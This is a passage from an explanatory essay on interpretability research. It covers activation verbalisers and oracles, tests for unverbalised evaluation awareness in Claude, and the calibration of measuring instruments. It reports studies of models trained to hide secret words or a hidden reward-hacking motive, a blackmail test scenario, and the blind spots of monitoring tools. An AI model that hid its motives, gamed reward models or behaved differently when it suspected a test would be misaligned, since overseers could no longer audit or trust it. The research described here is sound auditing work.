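These were small models and early methods, however, and later experiments are more encouraging. They use models trained to hide a secret word, like the one from Cywiński and colleagues. The word is not in the prompt, so reconstructing the prompt doesn't reveal it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied natural language autoencoders to twelve such models. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested, although the verbalisers had learned only from the original models, before those models were trained to hide a word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model hiding the word and gave the verbaliser the difference, which revealed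 the word for most of the models.

So some verbalisers do report information from the activations that is absent from the text. The two sets of results may be compatible. "Moon" is an ordinary word already in the verbaliser's vocabulary, and the activation only needs to indicate which word to use. The invented biographies required the verbaliser to report facts it had never learned, which is probably much harder.

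### Readers with blind spots

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions, such as "What is the secret word?" This is convenient, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10%, and that confident inventions were harder to spot in its answers than in an unprompted explanation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) list hallucination and vagueness among the main problems. They improved the training in four ways, but the oracles' abilities improved only marginally.

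An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate when it was unsure. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on secret words, with 6,000 trials for each method and oracle. They asked each oracle to name the word and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also sampled its answer twenty times and counted how often the most common one appeared. The last two columns give the AUROC of each confidence score for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

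| Model | Right in its own words | Right when choosing from 20 words | Usefulness of stated confidence | Usefulness of agreement over 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement between samples was much more informative, though a score that ranks answers well may still be badly calibrated as a probability. The oracles also did better when they chose from a list of the 20 possible words, because in free text they often wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password". Random guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time, so the activations clearly made a difference, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret would not have such a list.

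An oracle can also fail to report one thing in particular. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from a model hiding the word "leaf" made it worse at finding "leaf", although they had expected it to become especially good at this. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding some other word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word named it 35% of the time.

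A probe on the oracle's internal states could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance, even when the oracle didn't say it. When the researchers undid the oracle's special training in some of its middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers. Perhaps the word was present in every training activation and never helped to distinguish one right answer from another, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, the training treated the hidden word the same way as the sentence about Carthage.

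This is awkward for auditing, because training the reader on the suspect model seems sensible. But doing so doesn't always cause a blind spot. In one of Anthropic's tests, the verbaliser started as a copy of a model with a hidden motive, and its output still mentioned the motive.

### Testing for a belief that nobody can observe

In experiments with secret words, researchers know the right answer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no such answer when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They instead checked whether the readings rose and fell when they should. For each transcript, they generated an explanation for each of 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, and a second model flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test.

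Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that the method flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected anything.

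The ordinary transcripts come closest to providing known correct answers, because Claude was not being tested in them. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The explanations probably reflected the topic of the conversation, which supports Šekrst and Geld's objection that the underlying state may not be a belief about being tested.

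The researchers tried to push Claude's activations towards awareness of a test, using the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a similar prompt that did not. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction made the flags more common and subtracting it made them less common. This shows that the verbaliser can detect a signal the researchers put there, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude's unedited activations represented.

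When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the flags became less common or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The most troubling result was that, in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the explanations indicated suspicion. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% does not mean that Claude suspects a test 20% of the time.

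An easier approach is to ask the model directly. In a small trial reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described the film *Her* and got three of fourteen details wrong. An oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong, and asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a verbaliser when testing for awareness: a model might not answer honestly, and a question might prompt it to work out something it had not already considered.

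Researchers can also study a model in which they have created evaluation awareness themselves. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether such a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It asks the question with the two words in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever word came last.

### Reading the reader

A verbaliser resembles the viewer inside the head, except that researchers built it and put it outside the model it reads. The old regress does not follow, because nobody uses the verbaliser to explain how the first model thinks. But a similar regress arises when we try to check the verbaliser. It has internal states too, and Bersia and Gaintseva had to probe them to find out why their oracles failed. If we used a second verbaliser to read the first, we would have the same doubts about the second.

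The checking can stop when it reaches evidence that doesn't depend on another reader. This is the main defence of these tools, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make it. They use explanations to suggest hypotheses, look for recurring themes, and then test the hypotheses by other means.

In their best example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One user had mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause. But the explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the training data. Anyone with access to the data could check this claim, so it did not matter how many other claims in the explanations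 were false.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and relied on that. A separate analysis of which features influenced the output supported this.

Anthropic also tested whether a natural language autoencoder helps with a whole investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the network that scores answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to find the motive behind these habits without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

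A hypothesis about a model's belief is harder to test than one about its training data. Researchers can search the training data for mismatched translations, but they have no similar record of whether Claude suspected it was being tested. They can only keep varying the situation and Claude's internal state to rule out other explanations, such as a reaction to how artificial the prompt looks.

The defence also works only when an explanation mentions the problem. Šekrst and Geld worry that if a verbaliser reports no problem, regulators will treat that as evidence that the model has none. But a verbaliser can miss a problem for many reasons. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so researchers can realistically read only a sample of a long transcript, and each version reads a single layer. In the test with the hidden motive, the successful autoencoder read a layer just before the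 middle of the model. Another version, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned the model's individual habits but did not mention the motive behind them.

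## What agreement between models or instruments can establish

The makers of the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to check them against. To show that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed to compare its expansion with a series of known temperatures, which they couldn't know without a working thermometer. Researchers testing an activation verbaliser have much the same problem when they have no independent record of what the model believes.

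### How people learned to measure temperature

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists got out of this circle. They started from the feeling of hot and cold. Liquid in a tube rises near a fire and falls in snow, which agrees with that feeling well enough for the tube to deserve some trust. People could then use the tube to correct the feeling. Locke's basin of water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height anywhere in the basin. People can also use the tube to predict things that they can't predict by touch, such as which of two objects will warm the other. In this process, which Chang calls epistemic iteration, people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original.

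Scientists revised the marks on the thermometer scale in the same way. They first set one mark using boiling water. With thermometers marked this way, they found that water does not always boil at the same temperature, even at the same air pressure. The temperature of steam varied less, so they used steam instead.

Spacing the degrees between the marks was harder. One method was to mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and call the result 50. But this assumes that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which nobody could check without a thermometer already known to be accurate. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault relied on a weaker requirement called comparability. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of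 water but diverged at higher temperatures. Air thermometers agreed with one another much more closely.

When instruments disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong if they share a fault. Agreement between methods with different faults is better evidence. Ordinary thermometers fail in a pottery kiln, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated temperature from how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 degrees Fahrenheit, while the modern figure is about 1,760. Other people used the expansion of platinum or the amount of ice that a hot metal could melt, and their results were far lower than Wedgwood's and closer to each other.

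Suppose the corridor robot's lamp is on a tenth of the time, and two copies of the robot stand at the same place. They always agree, and they are right 90% of the time, the same as one robot alone. Suppose instead that one of the two robots counts wheel turns. Its wheels slip on a tenth of its journeys, whether or not the lamp is on, and when they slip it reports one of the other 20 half-metre marks at random. The two robots are both right 81% of the time, and they agree on a wrong answer at most 0.05% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/20). When they agree, they are therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the two copies.

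### A network that copies human reports

We could also try to measure heat by asking people to touch things and say how hot they feel, then training a network to predict their reports. The network would be quicker than asking people, but it would lack two useful properties of a thermometer. A thermometer gives a number that means the same to everyone and is easy to compare. That number also lets us predict what will happen in a wide range of situations. For example, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms.

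The network would instead learn what people say. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, so the network would rate the metal one as colder, but no heat flows between them when they touch. People had to discover a regularity in nature to build a thermometer, and training a network on reports skips that step.

Some proposals for automating interpretability have the same weakness. Researchers would examine parts of a network and write explanations, and a second network trained to write similar ones would also learn the researchers' mistakes. A verbaliser that is first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about a text has this problem too, and later training does not reliably correct it.

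### One world, many models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The main evidence for this ambitious claim is agreement between models. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects, so networks that model either set well enough should end up with similar representations.

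Each network arranges its internal states differently, so researchers compare two networks by their patterns of similarity rather than number by number. For each pair of items, they take one network's two internal states, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The table of these sums is called the network's kernel.

| Item | Image network | Text network |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
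| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The two networks use different numbers for every item, but both give 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car, so their kernels are identical.

Kernel alignment is a score for how closely two kernels match. Huh and colleagues mainly used one based on nearest neighbours. For each item *i*, they found the *k* most similar items according to each network and counted how many appeared in both lists:

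score = average over *i* of |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) are the two lists. If *k* is 10 and the lists share three items, that item scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that could solve more tasks were more alike. They also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the better it aligned with the image networks. The highest alignment score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for chance, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong alignment.

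They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world made of separate events. One common kind of network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under certain assumptions, its kernel entry for observations *a* and *b* will equal, apart from a constant,

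log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. This is 0 for things that appear together as often as chance predicts, and about 1.6 for things that appear together five times as often. If every event produces its own distinct image and its own distinct sentence, images and sentences have the same probabilities, so both networks arrive at the same kernel.

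Real observation functions are not one-to-one in this way, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The corridor robot's sensor gives 11 in two different situations, and probably no photograph could convey that someone believes in freedom of speech. The argument also concerns only how often things occur together. These counts can reflect the world, as they do for place names, but a network can match them without representing anything else about the things.

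### How much of the agreement is real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. Some of the evidence for convergence uses a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole kernels instead of nearest neighbours. Researchers subtract the averages from each kernel and calculate

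CKA = ⟨*K*<sub>A</sub>, *K*<sub>B</sub>⟩ / (‖*K*<sub>A</sub>‖ × ‖*K*<sub>B</sub>‖)

where ⟨*K*<sub>A</sub>, *K*<sub>B</sub>⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose both networks assign random states to 1,000 items, with many thousands of numbers in each state. Random lists that long are nearly unrelated to each other, so in both kernels each item is similar only to itself. The kernels therefore look alike, although neither network has learned anything.

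Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 possible pairs, and the more pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

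corrected score = max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With a τ of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0. Across 204 pairs of language and image networks, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this correction. The same correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

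Nearest neighbours may not be very informative when the collection is small. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may just be other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched much larger collections for closer matches.

| Pictures and captions searched | Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | Overlap of single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
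| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With more pictures to choose from, an image network may pick another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car. Both choices are sensible. The overlap is still above chance, which would be less than 0.000001 for ten neighbours among 15 million, so the networks do share some structure. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement in larger collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

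Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Looking for ten neighbours in a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, which explains at least some of the drop. They also found a problem with the correction for size. Applying it to the best match across all layers turned a rising trend in one family of language models (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they chose the layers in advance, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction. They therefore regard convergence on overall structure as an open question.

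Some similarity between models has nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. A random network tends to give similar inputs similar states, so two random networks can represent their inputs in similar ways before either has learned anything. By contrast, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that trained models agree on the direction from one item to another, and takes this as evidence of a shared model of reality.

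### Agreement about what?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what they converge to. Landau and Keren argue that alignment scores could not settle this, because the scores compare only relations among internal states and so face the disjunction problem.

If the docking robot and the solar panel robot have the same weights, every alignment score between them will be perfect, but on Shea's theory their states are about different things. If somebody switches on the lamp, the states still match, but only one of them is now wrong.

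Landau and Keren say a stronger case for the Platonic hypothesis would have to identify which internal states carry content, how later processing uses them and how they contribute to success or failure at a task. Without such an account, the evidence fits the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also question whether it makes sense to assess content without specifying a task.

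Even perfect agreement between models can be uninformative if they share training data. If Poland moved its capital tomorrow, a hundred language models trained on last year's text would all still name Warsaw. They would agree because they had learned from similar text, whether or not it was correct. Agreement is evidence about the world only to the extent that the models are unlikely to share the same errors.

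It is hard to tell how independent real models are of one another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's type of architecture predicted alignment better than its developer or data source. In most of the models tested, words on related topics clustered more reliably than true synonyms, which suggests that the models had learned which words appear together. The paper does not settle how independent the models are, partly because models with similar architectures often have similar training.

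An image network and a language model have less in common, so agreement between them is better evidence. But they are less independent than the light sensor and the wheel counter, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and described many of the photographs in words. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models alike even if other ways of representing the world would work.

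### Equally accurate, but not interchangeable

Two models can also do equally well on every standard test and still fail Regnault's test. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to estimate air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar average errors, estimated their own uncertainty about as reliably and handled noise about equally well. But the difference between their temperature estimates changed systematically with the temperature.

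For example, suppose one model gives 14.8 degrees when the true temperature is 15, and 30.2 when it is 30, while another gives 15.2 and 29.8. Both have the same average error, but the first exaggerates differences in temperature and the second understates them. Anyone who switched models halfway through a study would record a change in the climate that had not happened.

Žliobaitė calls agreement between such models "measurement stability", and argues that without it their outputs are useful predictions but not measurements of a well-defined quantity. This seems too strong for this experiment, where the differences were only a few tenths of a degree and we can compare both models with the recorded temperature. When Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed, he looked for a better kind of thermometer rather than concluding that mercury measured nothing. The problem is more serious when there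 is no agreed value to correct the outputs against, as with a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Two equally successful readouts of that suspicion might track different things.

### Six instruments that gave wrong readings

A broken interpretability tool usually gives a plausible number instead of an error message. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes six such failures from research into what makes language models refuse harmful requests. The research used the open models OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

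| Apparent finding | Warning sign | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo's state just before it answers has little to do with morality | Directions already known to be moral score 0.40 to 0.47, while random ones can reach 0.557 | The test cannot detect anything at that token |
| One very large entry in Llama's activations, with 32% of the variation, distorts every measurement | The 32% comes from tokens in the request, not the token where the model decides | The entry causes no such problem at the deciding token |
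| No direction in Qwen's activations stands out as moral | The score to beat, from random directions, is already 0.92 out of 1 | One entry has 59% of the variation, and most random directions line up with it |
| Certain parts of OLMo contribute strongly to refusal | The contributions add up to 3.05 times the total | The calculation omits a rescaling step in OLMo's design |
| Added reasoning can push GPT-OSS towards refusal but not away from it | The uncertainty range for this result has zero width | The attempts to prevent refusal used requests that the model always refused, and stronger reasoning changed 6 of 10 answers |
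| Edits push Llama towards refusal much more easily than away from it, unlike OLMo | Edits away from refusal work at earlier layers but not at the layer tested | Llama has already decided by that layer, and most of the difference disappears at an earlier one |

The failure in the first row comes from geometry. An activation may have thousands of entries but vary in only a few independent ways. Researchers can estimate how many with the participation ratio,

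PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal amounts of 1 give 16/4 = 4. Amounts of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. At the token where OLMo decides whether to refuse, the ratio was 14.7.

The test measured how much of a direction lies within a three-dimensional space of moral directions. A random direction in *d* dimensions typically scores about √(3/*d*). A score of 0.45 would be striking in 3,000 dimensions, where the typical score is 0.03, but it is what chance alone gives in 14.7 dimensions.

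Reblitz-Richardson's main safeguard is to test the instrument on something known to be present and something known to be absent, at the same place in the same model, before using it on an unknown case. Another is to check whether the same edit affects a different outcome. In Llama, swapping harmful content for harmless content changed the model's moral judgement consistently, which showed that the edit worked even though it changed the refusal signal erratically. The refusal signal was erratic because the model was already refusing nearly every harmful request.

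All of this comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. The list includes only failures that somebody noticed, and one error had already reached publication. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the size of the activations. The safeguards did not catch this mistake, which came to light in a fresh reading of the published result.

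### Units and noise levels for neurons

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tried to give readings of single neurons a unit, a noise level and a statement of when the instrument works, like those a thermometer has. The neurons were in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. The concepts were 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop, which repeats a set of instructions.

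For each element, Wilam generated one set of prompts that used it normally and another that contained the same word in a different role, such as "for" inside a comment. A neuron's response to each prompt was then expressed in units of its ordinary variation:

*z* = (activation − ordinary average) / ordinary spread

Suppose a neuron normally averages 3 with a spread of 0.5. If it averages 4.5 on loops and 3.5 on comments, its *z* values are 3 and 1. Its score for loops is the difference, 2. A neuron with the same averages but a spread of 10 would score only 0.1.

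Wilam produced every set of prompts twice, with different surrounding code, to measure how much the scores varied by chance. The two patterns of scores had a typical similarity of 0.986 for the trained model, where 1 means identical, and about 0.71 for the same network with random weights. Removing the neurons with the highest scores harmed the model's predictions more than removing random neurons did for 14 of the 16 elements Wilam could test.

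The repeated prompts show that the reading is repeatable, but they could share a fault, as two thermometers of the same type could. The removal test is therefore better evidence that the neurons do something. The readings also depended on the choice of prompts. Changing the mixture of surrounding code typically moved the readings 2.34 times as much as generating new prompts from the same mixture did.

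The unit of measurement could mislead. As training continued, the total response grew for 144 of 169 elements when Wilam measured it in units of ordinary spread, but shrank for 148 in raw numbers. The ordinary spread had been shrinking, which made each response look larger. Wilam therefore uses raw numbers to compare sizes. So far, the method has been checked on only one model.

### Calibrating on a network with a known mechanism

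People can check a new thermometer by putting it in ice water, where it should read 0°C. The nearest equivalent for an interpretability tool is a network whose mechanism is already known. Researchers can build one by translating a small program into network weights, so they know what every weight does. A tool that gives wrong results on such a network is unlikely to be reliable on a harder one. Researchers can also plant a fact in an ordinary model, as in the experiments with secret words, but then they know only what the model has learned, not how it stores it.

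Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that automatically written explanations of features can score well even on random structure. A high score therefore means little until researchers have compared it with the score for a random network, which has no learned structure to explain.

A tool that works on a known network may fail on an unfamiliar one. Hand-built networks tend to keep their variables separate, whereas trained networks often pack many overlapping signals into the same activations. The six failures include direct evidence that calibration does not always carry over, even between ordinary language models of similar size. Adding up contributions worked on Llama and Qwen but gave three times the true total on OLMo. The comparison with random directions worked on OLMo but failed on Llama and Qwen. This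 sort of problem is why Wilam requires new checks for every model.

Using several tools helps only if they could reveal different things. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. If every tool that researchers try on a network is sensitive to the same few properties, the results may all show two states as alike when the states differ in a property that none of the tools can detect.

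Scientists learned to measure temperatures in kilns by comparing new methods with older ones where both worked, and comparing the new methods with one another where the older ones failed. Interpretability researchers can similarly move in small steps from networks they understand to ones they don't, and plant a known signal in the model they are studying to see whether their tools detect it. But a planted signal may be stronger or simpler than one that arose in ordinary training. If the model's own representation that it might be in a test takes a different form from the planted signal, a tool could detect the planted signal every time and still miss the model's own representation.
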